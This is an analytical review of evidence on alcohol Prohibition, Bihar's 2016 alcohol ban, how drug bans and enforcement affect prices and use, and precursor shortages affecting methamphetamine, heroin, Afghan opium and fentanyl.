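The second finding is weak. Actual arrests from 1923 on were still 36 to 52 percent below their pre-1918 average, and in the model other causes, including the proportion of young people, account for the gap. A drop of one percentage point in the share of the population aged 15 to 24 cuts arrests in the model by about a third. But this age group made up nearly a fifth of Americans, so losing one point should have cut arrests by around 5 percent even if young people had accounted for all of them. The age figure probably reflects something else that changed in the same years, perhaps the ban itself. The data also cover too few years to separate the causes well. Age structure, income, taxes and the ban were the same for every city in a given year, so including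 hundreds of cities adds little information about their effects.

Police may also have changed how they handled drunkenness. Arrests would understate drinking if officers were lenient with drunks to make Prohibition look successful, or if they began to record drunkenness as a liquor offence. Stricter policing would make arrests overstate drinking.

### Prices and elasticity

Estimates of alcohol prices vary as widely as estimates of drinking. Jacks and colleagues cite historical work that puts prices under Prohibition at at least five times their earlier level, while prices roughly tripled according to Warburton's figures. Irving Fisher, an economist who campaigned for Prohibition, compared prices in 1916 and 1928. Thornton reports that Fisher found increases of 270 percent for spirits, 433 percent for brandy and more than 700 percent for beer.

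Dills and Miron point out that Fisher and Warburton did not adjust for inflation. Prices in general rose by about 75 percent between the periods being compared, so in real terms spirits in Fisher's figures cost only about 2.1 times as much as before and beer about 4.6 times. Even without the adjustment, Warburton's lowest prices for some drinks were below pre-Prohibition prices. Drinkers had good reason to stock up wherever liquor was cheap, so they may have paid much less than the average quoted price.

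If drinking settled at 60 to 70 percent of its earlier level, we can work out the elasticity of demand that each price rise implies. This elasticity is the logarithm of the quantity ratio divided by the logarithm of the price ratio.

| Price compared with before the ban | Elasticity if drinking was at 60% | Elasticity if drinking was at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | -0.74 | -0.51 |
| 3 times | -0.46 | -0.32 |
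| 5 times | -0.32 | -0.22 |

Demand is inelastic in every case. If prices tripled, drinkers spent 1.8 to 2.1 times as much as before on 30 to 40 percent less alcohol. This fits Thornton's statement that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it.

The calculation assumes that Americans in the late 1920s would have bought as much alcohol as before at the old price, which is doubtful. Some people must have stopped drinking because of the law itself and not the price. If they account for part of the fall, drinkers were less sensitive to price than the table implies. But incomes rose in the 1920s, and some people may have found forbidden liquor more attractive. If these changes increased demand, higher prices must have reduced drinking by more than the totals show, and drinkers were more sensitive to price than the table implies.

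Miron (1999), in a paper also called *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, found that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and thought it might even have increased it. He offered three explanations: inelastic demand, the appeal of forbidden fruit, and prices that did not rise much because bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations cheaply. He found some support in the data for the last.

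Dills and Miron were puzzled that cirrhosis fell so little. They assumed that prices rose by 500 percent and reasoned that, with a middling elasticity, this should have nearly eliminated cirrhosis. After adjustment for inflation, that sixfold price is only about 3.4 times the old level, which makes the small decline less puzzling. With a constant elasticity of -0.5, drinking would then fall by 46 percent and cirrhosis by 22 to 35 percent, not far above their own estimate of the decline in cirrhosis. Cirrhosis may also be a poor guide to moderate drinking. Dills and Miron cite evidence that the heaviest drinkers hardly respond to price, so light drinkers may have cut back more than the death rates suggest.

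### Beer and spirits

Prohibition reduced beer drinking far more than spirits drinking. Before the ban, Americans spent about equal amounts on each. Thornton, drawing on Warburton and Fisher, reports that production moved almost entirely to spirits and fortified wine during the ban, and that Americans drank more spirits than before.

The main reason is bulk. A gallon of pure alcohol takes up about 21 gallons as beer but less than 2.5 gallons as whiskey, so a smuggler could carry roughly nine times as much alcohol in a truckload of whiskey. Beer also came from large breweries that were hard to hide, whereas a small still could fit in an apartment. The legal exceptions helped spirits too, as sales of liquor by doctors and hospitals doubled between 1923 and 1931. Beer's one advantage was that breweries could still make near beer, which they did by brewing real beer and then removing most of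 the alcohol. Some sold the beer with the alcohol still in it.

We can use official figures for 1910–14 to estimate roughly how far beer consumption fell. They put consumption per person at 20.4 gallons of beer and 1.46 proof gallons of spirits (a proof gallon is half alcohol), or about 0.97 gallons of pure alcohol from beer and 0.73 from spirits. If total drinking fell by 30 to 40 percent and spirits did not fall at all, beer must have fallen by 53 to 70 percent. Under the same assumption about spirits, Warburton's estimate of a 20 percent fall in total drinking implies that beer fell by at least 35 percent. If spirits increased, the drop in beer would be larger. Beer is unlikely to have disappeared, because that would have cut total drinking by 57 percent unless people drank much more of something else.

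Prohibition thus did the most damage to the part of the trade that relied on large, visible plants. It also pushed drinkers towards stronger alcohol, which campaigners against saloons presumably had not wanted.

### Did drinking rise after repeal?

Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition. If the ban had been holding drinking down, one would expect a jump when it ended. Drinking took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. Cirrhosis deaths did not jump after repeal either, but this is weaker evidence because a new drinker may take many years to develop the disease.

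Jacks and colleagues use recorded sales and find an even slower recovery. Consumption per person was 37 percent of its 1910 peak in 1934 and 58 percent in 1939, and it did not pass the peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure is well below Miron and Zwiebel's 60 to 70 percent, partly because drinking was unusually high in 1910 and partly because sales records leave out what bootleggers were still selling.

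Sceptics can take the flat level of drinking around 1933 as a sign that the ban had almost stopped working, and that something else explains why Americans drank less than in 1910. Jacks and colleagues read the same low level as a sign that the ban had worked and changed people's habits for decades. Someone who turned 21 in 1925 had never been able to walk into a legal saloon, and might not take up drinking at 30 just because bars reopened.

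The Great Depression complicates both readings. Jacks and colleagues note that cigarette smoking, which was legal throughout, fell by about 15 percent per person between 1929 and 1933. Low incomes probably reduced drinking too, which helps explain why it was so far below its 1910 level. But they do not explain why drinking didn't jump after repeal, because incomes were also low in the last years of Prohibition and had begun to recover by 1934.

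Prices may explain better than habits why drinking did not jump after repeal. New alcohol taxes and the remaining dry laws kept legal liquor from becoming as cheap or as easy to buy as before 1920. If bootleggers had also become more efficient by 1933, repeal may not have cut prices by much. In that case, the lack of a jump is weak evidence of how much people would have drunk if the government had never banned alcohol. The national totals cannot show whether habits or prices mattered more, since both would produce a slow recovery.

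### Infant deaths and later health

Comparing places that ended Prohibition at different times is a better test, because the Depression affected all of them. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) compares American counties from 1933 to 1939. When a county allowed alcohol sales, its infant death rate rose by 4.0 percent, or 2.4 deaths per 1,000 births. In dry counties next to wet ones, the rate rose by 4.7 percent, presumably because residents could buy alcohol across the county line. By these estimates, repeal caused 26,960 infant deaths in total.

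The likely cause is drinking during pregnancy, whose dangers few people understood in the 1930s. If so, repeal increased drinking, at least among pregnant women, and the ban was still having some effect when it ended. We cannot tell from the study how much more people drank. Deaths also rose at least as much in dry counties as in the wet counties where dry-county residents would have had to buy their alcohol, which is a little odd, although the two estimates are close.

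Some of the harm seems to have lasted a lifetime. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues (2023), in *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, studied people born between 1930 and 1941 and counted their deaths from 1990 to 2004. Those born after their state allowed alcohol sales had death rates 3.3 percent higher than those born under a state ban. Children who were already a few years old when their state changed its law showed no such increase, which suggests that the harm came from exposure to alcohol before birth. The extra deaths came from causes such as heart disease and stroke, while deaths in car accidents, which alcohol before birth should not affect, did not rise.

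The design probably understates the effect, because it counts a state as wet once any of its counties allowed sales. Many of the people it treats as exposed were born in dry counties. The main weakness is that only Kansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma stayed dry throughout, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they are a fair comparison. The result held after adjusting for how badly the Depression had hit each state and for New Deal spending.

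Research on the start of the dry laws is consistent with this. *In utero and childhood exposure to alcohol and old age mortality* (2023) used Social Security death records linked to the 1940 census to study men born between 1900 and 1930. Those exposed to state or federal bans early in life lived about two months (0.17 years) longer on average, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025). This average covers everyone born under a ban, most of whose mothers would have drunk little or nothing anyway.

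Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, studied deaths at the time of the state bans of 1900–1920. They found that prohibition significantly reduced the combined number of deaths from alcohol-related disease and poor decisions. Dills and Miron had found that state laws had almost no effect on cirrhosis, but Law and Marks had the advantage of dating each ban from when enforcement began and accounting for counties that were already dry.

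However, the county data they relied on contain many errors. Jacks and colleagues checked the records for a few states and found that about three quarters of the entries were wrong. Ohio, for example, is listed as entirely dry after an 1883 vote that the courts threw out. Random errors usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, so the finding may well hold once the data are corrected, but these errors may not be random.

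Even without that finding, the studies of infants and later life are hard to reconcile with the view that the ban had stopped working by 1933.

### Bihar's ban of 2016

Researchers studying a modern ban can ask people directly how much they drink. In April 2016 the Indian state of Bihar, with about 130 million people, banned the manufacture, transport, sale and consumption of alcohol. The government introduced the ban almost overnight and enforced it strictly. Unlike the American federal law, the ban applied to drinkers as well as sellers.

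Chakrabarti, Christopher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a large-scale alcohol ban on population-level alcohol intake*, used national health surveys from just before the ban and from 2019–21. They compared 10,733 men in Bihar with 38,674 in three neighbouring states that did not introduce a ban. The share who drank at least once a week changed as follows:

| | 2015–16 | 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|
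| Bihar | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Neighbouring states | 10.3% | 10.4% |

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without a ban Bihar would have changed by as much as the neighbouring states did. After adjusting for age, wealth and other differences, Chakrabarti and colleagues estimate that the ban cut the share of men who drank every week by 7.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.6 to 9.6), roughly halving it. The effect was still there three to five years later. The share of women who reported emotional violence from their husbands also fell by 4.8 points relative to the other states, and the share who reported sexual violence fell by 5.5 points.

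Some men probably lied to the interviewers, because drinking had become a crime in Bihar. Chakrabarti and colleagues also found that fewer men were overweight, which is harder to fake because the surveyors weighed them. But that drop was 5.6 percentage points, almost as large as the drop in weekly drinking. If it came only from men who gave up weekly drinking, nearly four in five of them would have had to be overweight before the ban and slim down after it. More likely, other men cut back too, or something besides alcohol changed in Bihar. The estimate is also imprecise, and its lower limit of 2.2 points would be much easier to believe.

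Bihar's result is a little larger than Miron and Zwiebel's estimate for the later years of Prohibition, but the Indian figure tracks weekly drinking, while the American one estimates total alcohol consumption. If a man switched from drinking every week to drinking heavily once a month, he would no longer count in the Indian figure, but much of his alcohol would still count in the American one. Bihar also started with far fewer drinkers, so the police had a much smaller market to suppress. Before the ban, only 15 percent of its men drank weekly, and under 1 percent of women drank at all.

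Kerala, another Indian state, temporarily banned bars that served liquor, and Basu, Byambasuren and Chau (2026) tracked drinking through the ban and its reversal. Drinking fell only in bars and only among wealthier households, and it returned to its earlier level once the bars reopened. This is some evidence against the idea that a ban changes habits permanently, though Kerala's drinkers could still buy alcohol elsewhere and had much less time to lose the habit than Americans had under Prohibition.

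## Do drug bans keep drugs expensive, and does tougher enforcement add to the price?

Cocaine and heroin probably cost several times what they would if they were legal. Yet both drugs became much cheaper in the United States while it was imprisoning far more dealers, so the effect of a ban should be considered separately from the effect of enforcing it harder. The price data are better than those for alcohol during Prohibition, for which researchers have only scattered quotations, because American drug agents have bought cocaine and heroin for decades and had laboratories test their purity.

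### Cocaine, heroin and espresso

Some legal products sell for about as many times the cost of their raw materials as cocaine does, according to the economist Miron's 2003 paper *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*. The coca leaf needed for a gram of pure cocaine cost 36 to 57 cents in Peru, and the gram sold for $122 in the United States, about 262 times as much. People who argue that bans raise prices enormously often rely on this kind of comparison between a drug's street price and the price of the crop it comes from.

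| Product | Retail price as a multiple of the crop's price |
|---|---|
| Ground coffee | 3–3.5 |
| Cigarettes | 30 |
| Milk chocolate | 88 |
| Espresso drink | 126–148 |
| Cocaine | 262 |
| Hot chocolate in a coffee bar | 441 |
| Beer in a bar or restaurant | 556 |
| Heroin | 844 |

The estimated effect of the ban on cocaine's price depends on which product legal cocaine would resemble. The ban multiplies the price by about 80 if legal cocaine would sell like ground coffee, but only doubles it if it would sell like espresso. For heroin, the multiple is in the hundreds using ground coffee and about six using espresso. Miron leans towards the espresso comparison because street drugs, like espresso, are sold in small amounts that are ready to use.

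The espresso comparison probably understates how much a ban raises the price heavy users pay. Espresso costs more than beans because customers pay for a barista, a machine and a place to sit. If a gram of cocaine makes about 20 doses, a café selling single doses for $3 would take in $60 a gram, half the street price, as the comparison implies. But a daily user would presumably buy cocaine by the gram from a shop and pay much less, as coffee drinkers do when they buy beans.

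Miron's other method uses the price of legal cocaine, which doctors use as a local anaesthetic and laboratories use in drug tests. Legal cocaine cost $49.30 a gram when bought 100 grams at a time, more than the black-market price of $34.29. But only one company made bulk cocaine legally in the United States, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had found that European prices were 13 to 22 percent of the American price. Miron therefore divided the legal price by 5.7 to remove the monopoly markup, which brought it below $9, about a quarter of the black-market price. American doctors cannot prescribe heroin, so Miron had to use the prices of research-grade heroin and medical morphine instead, and estimated that black-market heroin cost 19 and 13 times as much as it would if legal, respectively.

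Using both methods, Miron estimated that the ban makes cocaine 2 to 4 times as expensive and heroin 6 to 19 times. Earlier researchers had estimated 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin. They attributed the whole price increase between farm and street to the ban, although legal goods also need shipping, storage and shops. They also overlooked costs that illegal sellers avoid, such as taxes, regulation and advertising, which Miron estimated roughly double the price of legal goods. Enforcement doubles or triples illegal sellers' costs through higher wages and seizures, not counting bribes or inefficient ways of working.

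Miron's figures for cocaine fit the 1990 cost breakdown by Caulkins and Reuter better than one might expect. In that breakdown, compensation for danger, importing, seizures and money laundering made up 79 to 84 percent of the price. Without these costs, cocaine would sell for about a fifth or a sixth as much. If taxes and other legal costs then doubled that price, cocaine would be 2.4 to 3.1 times as expensive under the ban as in a legal market, which is within Miron's range. The true multiple may be higher, because legal firms would also save money by packaging cocaine by machine.

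Cannabis gives a more direct test, because some American states have lifted their bans. According to Aziani, research by Reuter and colleagues shows that commercial legalisation lowered prices and raised potency, and that older users consumed more.

### How much does the higher price reduce drug use?

The newest review of the price elasticity of demand for drugs found a stronger response to price than an earlier review did. *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?* (Gallet, 2014) analysed 462 estimates, which averaged -0.33. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) added studies published up to June 2019 and found an average of about -0.9. Its averages for individual drugs were -0.79 for marijuana, -0.84 for cocaine, -0.94 for heroin and -1.08 for methamphetamine and similar drugs, though the last figure comes from only a few studies.

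The two reviews differ mainly because they measure different things. About half of the studies in Gallet's review estimated how price affects the number of people who use a drug, which economists call participation elasticity. Payne and colleagues left those studies out and looked at how much users consume. A price rise can lead some people to quit and others to cut down, so the full response could be larger than either review's figure, perhaps large enough for a ban to reduce what people spend on drugs.

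However, the -0.9 average relies heavily on experiments in which people say what they would buy at imaginary prices. Without the ten estimates that Payne and colleagues mark as experimental, the average falls to about -0.76. In one of the better studies they cover, Olmstead and others followed the daily purchases of 120 regular heroin users in the United States and also ran an experiment with them. Both methods gave -0.8.

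Heavy users may be much less likely than others to quit when prices rise. *The Demand for Illicit Drugs*, which used a survey of 49,802 people, estimates that a 10 percent rise in the price of heroin reduces the number of users by 8 to 9 percent. Among people under arrest, *Illicit Drug Use Among Arrestees and Drug Prices* estimates that the same rise reduces the number of heroin users by only about 0.9 percent and cocaine users by 1.7 percent, and by roughly twice as much in the long run. This matters because heavy users account for 84 percent of American spending on cocaine and 93 percent of spending on heroin, according to figures that Caulkins and Reuter cite. Still, addicted people who don't quit may use less.

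Combining Miron's price multiples with a constant elasticity gives a rough idea of how much the higher price alone reduces consumption.

| Drug | Price multiple | Reduction at -0.5 | Reduction at -0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 2–4 | 29–50% | 46–71% |
| Heroin | 6–19 | 59–77% | 80–93% |

The heroin figures deserve little trust, because nobody has estimated how users respond to a nineteenfold change in price. But even the lowest figure for cocaine is a substantial reduction. The black market's revenue depends even more on the elasticity. If the ban makes cocaine four times as expensive, buyers spend twice as much at an elasticity of -0.5, but only 15 percent more at -0.9.

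### Why did American cocaine get cheaper?

Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller in 2005 faced more than five times the risk of prison that one did in 1985. Over the same years, the purity-adjusted price of cocaine, meaning the price per gram of pure drug, fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, and heroin prices also fell substantially. If a gram of powder costs $100 and is half cocaine, its purity-adjusted price is $200.

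Imprisonment is a better measure of how tough American drug policy was than total drug arrests, which critics often use. About half of those arrests were for possessing marijuana, and few people went to prison for that. Arrests for heroin and cocaine peaked in 1989, but the number of people behind bars for drug offences rose continuously from 1980 to 2002. Meanwhile, the estimated number of frequent cocaine and heroin users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000. The user estimates rest on weak data, but more prisoners and fewer users imply that enforcement intensity rose sharply.

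Much of the price drop came in the 1980s, when cocaine was becoming a mass-market drug. The main smuggling route moved from Miami to the south-western border, and full-time street dealers replaced people who had sold to friends in nightclubs. The larger trade probably had lower costs per gram. The market may also have grown faster than enforcement in the early 1980s, which would have lowered cocaine dealers' risk per kilogram. Heroin dealers' risk would have fallen too, because the same police and courts dealt with both drugs. But lower risk can't explain why prices kept falling after 1985, when the risk to each dealer was rising.

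Drug dealing may also have become less violent, which would reduce the compensation dealers need. Cocaine users certainly got older, as the share of people entering treatment for cocaine who were over 40 rose from 15 percent in 1992 to 47 percent in 2006. Older dealers and customers are probably less violent. However, compensation for injury and death was a third of the price in 1990, so even if that danger had disappeared, the price would have fallen by only a third.

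Falling demand is another possible cause. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest that Americans turned away from cocaine partly because methamphetamine became so cheap. But if costs set the price, as in Reuter and Kleiman's model, fewer customers should not make cocaine much cheaper. If the police keep up their efforts, cocaine should become more expensive because each remaining dealer faces more risk.

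Tougher enforcement may still have kept prices higher than they would otherwise have been. Caulkins and Reuter cite Kuziemko and Levitt's estimate that cocaine prices would have fallen further if the United States had not imprisoned more people. In the 1990 cost breakdown, compensation to dealers for the risk of prison made up 24 percent of the price, so doubling that risk should raise the price by about 24 percent. At elasticities between -0.5 and -0.9, use would fall by 10 to 18 percent. That would be a real gain, but growing efficiency in the drug trade could easily hide it, and the country would have to imprison about twice as many cocaine dealers to achieve it.

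Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a modest level of enforcement, like that of the United States in 1980, produces most of the price increase that a drug ban can achieve. Any real threat of arrest makes dealers work inefficiently, and further arrests add to their risks but change how they work much less. They suggest that the United States could have halved its drug prisoner population of 500,000 with only modest effects on drug use.

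### Does extra enforcement raise prices at all?

Pollack and Reuter based their doubts about tougher enforcement on studies of arrests, imprisonment and seizures at different stages of the drug trade. A higher risk of any of these did not clearly raise prices even at the stage the police target, let alone on the street, and some weak evidence pointed the other way. Miron cites a study by DiNardo that compared cocaine seizures and prices across American states and years and found no sign that seizures raised prices. Miron also cites Yuan and Caulkins, who found that prices tended to be lower when police made more seizures.

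The last result does not show that seizures make drugs cheaper. When traffickers find a cheaper way to ship cocaine, they send more of it, prices fall and the police find more. To isolate the effect of enforcement, researchers need cases where it changed for reasons unrelated to the market. Such cases and good price data are both scarce, according to IDPC's *Une preuve de plus sur l’inefficacité des interventions de réduction de l’offre* (2014), a published comment on the review.

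Comparisons between countries give slightly more support to the idea that tougher enforcement raises prices. The United States punishes dealers more harshly than Britain does, so if enforcement raises prices, the markup between wholesalers and users should be larger there. In one set of estimates that Caulkins and Reuter report, the price per pure gram of cocaine rises about 3.2-fold between a one-kilogram sale and a one-gram sale in the United States, and about 2.5-fold in Britain. In the same estimates, however, the markup for heroin is almost the same in both countries.

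Pollack and Reuter accept that the evidence is too thin to say whether any particular crackdown will raise prices. They object to stopping at that conclusion, because governments spend billions and imprison hundreds of thousands of people partly in the belief that prices will rise. They think rich countries with strict enforcement should probably spend less on it, especially on measures that do a lot of social harm. Spending less seems reasonable for cocaine and heroin, given how much their prices fell while imprisonment rose, but the argument depends partly on who should bear the burden of proof.

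### Recent prices and purity

The pattern has continued with cocaine in Europe. Belgium seized 64 percent less cocaine in 2024 than in 2023, and the Netherlands 36 percent less, partly because of tougher operations at large ports, according to *Cocaine* (2026), a report by the European Union's drugs agency, EUDA. Traffickers responded by using smaller loads, smaller ports and semi-submersible boats. A shortage would have raised wholesale prices, but in the two countries they fell from around €25,000 a kilogram or more to €15,000–16,000 in 2025, according to GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), which draws on fieldwork by a network of organised-crime researchers.

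The street price of cocaine has fallen after adjusting for purity, although it looks steady without that adjustment. GI-TOC reports that €50 bought 0.9 to 1 gram at 30 to 40 percent purity in 2021–2024, and 0.6 to 0.7 grams at 70 to 80 percent purity in 2025–2026. Using the middle of each range, the price per pure gram fell from about €150 to about €103. GI-TOC also says that dealers' profits have grown substantially, but this seems inconsistent with its own figures, because the cocaine in a €50 sale cost about €8 at wholesale prices in both periods.

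GI-TOC's earlier purity figures also look too low. EUDA reports that average street purity in half of European countries was between 64 and 75 percent in 2024. In its longer series, which is more reliable, purity was 44 percent higher in 2024 than in 2014, while the price per gram fell. Even at a constant price per gram, that rise in purity would have made pure cocaine 31 percent cheaper. Because South American production grew strongly over the decade, we can't infer from these figures how cheap cocaine would be if the ports had been easier to use.

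The price of cocaine in the United States has fallen by about 25 percent to $60–75 a gram, according to AlterNet's *'Cocaine has never been more affordable' — thanks to Trump*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal attributes the drop partly to the government moving officers from cocaine to fentanyl and immigration. If that is right, enforcement had been keeping the price up, but more Colombian cocaine was also arriving, which may have lowered the price too.

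By contrast, the average purity of the fentanyl powder that the DEA tested fell from 19.2 percent in its 2024 report to 11.36 percent in its 2025 report, according to Filter's *DEA Annual Report*. If the street price per gram of powder stayed the same, the fentanyl in it became 69 percent more expensive.

### Preventing a market and shrinking one

Most of this evidence comes from drugs that many people already used. Caulkins and Reuter argue that enforcement is much more effective against a drug that few people have taken up. If the police can arrest 200 dealers a year, a dealer in a market of 400 has a 50 percent chance of arrest, while a dealer in a market of 10,000 has a 2 percent chance. Buyers in a small market also have trouble finding another seller when theirs goes to prison. People mostly learn large-scale smuggling from existing smugglers, so at first few people can replace those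 the police catch. Users also introduce their friends to a drug, so stopping one person from starting may stop several others.

Models with these features often have two stable outcomes, one with very little drug use and one with a lot. Between them is a tipping point, beyond which use keeps growing on its own. In most models, the tipping point is perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the level that use eventually reaches. A government may therefore have to act before the drug seems to be much of a problem.

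Pushing an established market back below the tipping point is far harder. Caulkins and Reuter say that China's suppression of opium in the 1950s was perhaps the last time a whole country did this, and they know of no democratic government that has. A ban on advanced AI would have to shrink the existing market for frontier AI, which companies already sell to the public, and prevent a market for superintelligence, which nobody sells yet.

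The evidence that enforcement can prevent a market is mostly indirect. Methamphetamine was popular on the American West Coast in 1995 but not in Missouri, where it was common 15 years later. Missourians probably didn't dislike the drug any more than Californians did, and legal products usually spread across the country much faster. The ban may therefore have delayed the drug's arrival by a decade or more. Another possible example is LSD, which became scarce around 2001, after the authorities imprisoned the largest producer. But dealers had relied on Grateful Dead concerts to distribute the drug, and the band's guitarist, Jerry Garcia, had died in 1995.

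Successful prevention is hard to study because researchers rarely collect good data on a drug before it becomes popular. A drug that the police suppressed early therefore looks much like one that nobody wanted. Pollack and Reuter point out that very few of the many attractive new drugs developed each decade gain a large market. Early enforcement may explain this, but so may fashion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar places that treated the same new drug differently from the start.

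## What happens when enforcement cuts off an essential ingredient?

Arresting more dealers has done little to make established drugs scarce, but governments have occasionally caused sharp shortages by cutting off something producers needed. The usual target is a precursor, a chemical needed to make a synthetic drug. Some of these shortages ended within months, while others lasted for years. In the largest recent case, American deaths from fentanyl began to fall steeply in 2023, and researchers still disagree about how much of the fall a shortage of precursors explains.

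Cutting off part of the supply of an essential ingredient can raise a drug's price much more than making the ingredient more expensive. Coca leaf is so cheap that a rise in its price would hardly affect cocaine users (unless each dealer adds a percentage markup). But if half of the leaf disappeared and nothing could replace it, traffickers could make only half as much cocaine, however much they were willing to pay. The street price would have to rise until buyers wanted only half as much. With a constant price elasticity of demand of -0.5, the price would quadruple, and with -0.9 it would slightly more than double. Anyone who still had leaf could then charge far more for it, which would give other people a strong reason to start growing coca.

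### Methamphetamine and cold medicine

In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (2009), by the economists Dobkin and Nicosia, measured the effects. Methamphetamine's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, treatment admissions fell by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall noticeably.

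The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. The evidence is unusually good because the shutdown was sudden and had nothing to do with demand. A precursor shortage can evidently reduce drug use greatly, but in this case producers soon found other supplies.

Small laboratories made methamphetamine from cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine. From 2004, states and then Congress required shops to keep these medicines behind the counter and limit how much each customer could buy. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that adopted such rules at different times. The rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent but had no clear effect on how much methamphetamine people used. The small laboratories probably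 made little of the national supply, most of which came from large producers who bought chemicals in bulk.

Many of those producers worked in Mexico, which banned pseudoephedrine in 2008. They switched to a recipe that starts from different chemicals. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that after the controls of the 2000s reduced supply for some months, methamphetamine became more available, more potent and more widely used.

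### Australia's heroin shortage of 2001

Heroin suddenly became scarce in Australia around the start of 2001. The price of a gram in Sydney rose by about half, and purity fell. Opioid overdose deaths dropped by 60 percent, according to *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026). Deaths stayed well below their 1999 peak for more than a decade, so the effects of this shortage lasted far longer than those of the American shortage of 1995.

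The cause of the shortage remains uncertain. Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Explanations of the Australian 'Heroin Shortage'*, thought that several factors combined, including police operations against the large syndicates that imported much of the country's heroin. Poppy growing was also declining in Myanmar, Australia's main source. Large importers are harder to replace than street dealers because few people have both a supplier in Asia and a way to get big shipments through Australian ports.

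Some users turned to other drugs, such as methamphetamine. Filter argues that the new harms from cutting off a drug usually cancel out or outweigh the benefits. Reuter told the magazine that the Australian shortage brought substantial benefits even though methamphetamine use rose. Reuter has the stronger case for Australia, because a rise in methamphetamine use would have to do enormous damage to outweigh a 60 percent fall in opioid deaths.

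### The Taliban's opium ban

Afghanistan used to grow about 80 percent of the world's illegal opium, the raw material for heroin. The Taliban banned poppy growing in April 2022, after farmers had planted that year's crop. In 2023 the planted area fell by 95 percent. The *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives the figures for 2022 to 2025, and Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) gives the newest figure.

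| Year | Hectares of opium poppy |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 233,000 |
| 2023 | 10,800 |
| 2024 | 12,800 |
| 2025 | 10,200 |
| 2026 | over 43,000 |

Opium production rose from about 300 tonnes in 2025 to just under 1,500 tonnes in 2026, the first significant increase since the ban. Farmers hid small plots inside cereal fields and walled compounds, or staggered their planting so that inspectors would miss some of the crop. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy in 2026. UNODC considers it too early to tell whether the increase is temporary, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026).

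The ban made opium much more profitable to grow. A kilogram cost less than $100 before the ban, $570 in 2025 and $500 in 2026. At $500 a kilogram, the 2026 crop is worth about $750 million. An average crop before the ban was about 6,000 tonnes, worth less than $600 million. So Afghan growers who defy the ban may now earn more in total from a quarter of the opium.

Many of them also have few other ways to make a living. In interviews for *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026), farmers in three provinces described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Two other Afghans had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy.

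The ban affected heroin users abroad slowly, because traffickers had large stocks of opium. In 2024 fewer people entered treatment for heroin in 17 of the 19 countries that reported figures, according to KabulNow (2026). But the UN's *World Drug Report* did not find early signs of falling heroin supplies in Europe until 2026.

### The fentanyl shortage

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, so its makers need chemicals rather than poppy fields. China restricted fentanyl-type drugs during Trump's first term, and Mexican criminal groups responded by making fentanyl themselves from Chinese precursor chemicals. Annual US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third.

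*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade sharply reduced these deaths. It suggests more tentatively that Chinese government action caused the disruption. Petrova describes the paper's evidence in detail.

The purity of the fentanyl powder that the DEA tested fell from a peak of about 25 percent in 2023 to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it instead of charging more, so a fall in purity is a common sign of scarcity. American police also made 37 percent fewer fentanyl seizures in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023, although they had no obvious reason to try less hard.

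Drug users noticed a shortage too. Complaints on the discussion site Reddit about a fentanyl "drought" jumped in July 2023 and became so common that moderators temporarily banned them. When the ban ended in mid-2024, the complaints surged again. Vangelov and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl, but the complaints are a separate source of evidence from the DEA's laboratory results.

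In Canada, opioid deaths began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with hospital admissions and ambulance calls. Canadian dealers also began to replace fentanyl with chemically similar drugs. A fight between Mexican cartels or better policing of the US border should have had little effect on Canada, because Canadian traffickers mainly import precursors and make their own fentanyl, while most American fentanyl arrives from Mexico as a finished drug. Mexican and Canadian producers both relied on Chinese precursors, so Vangelov and colleagues looked for a cause in China.

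### Did China cause it?

China agreed to act against precursor sellers around the time Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, months after American deaths had started to fall. Humphreys suggests China may have begun its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution think tank doubts this because relations with Washington were tense in early 2023 and China would have wanted credit for its help. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports both views.

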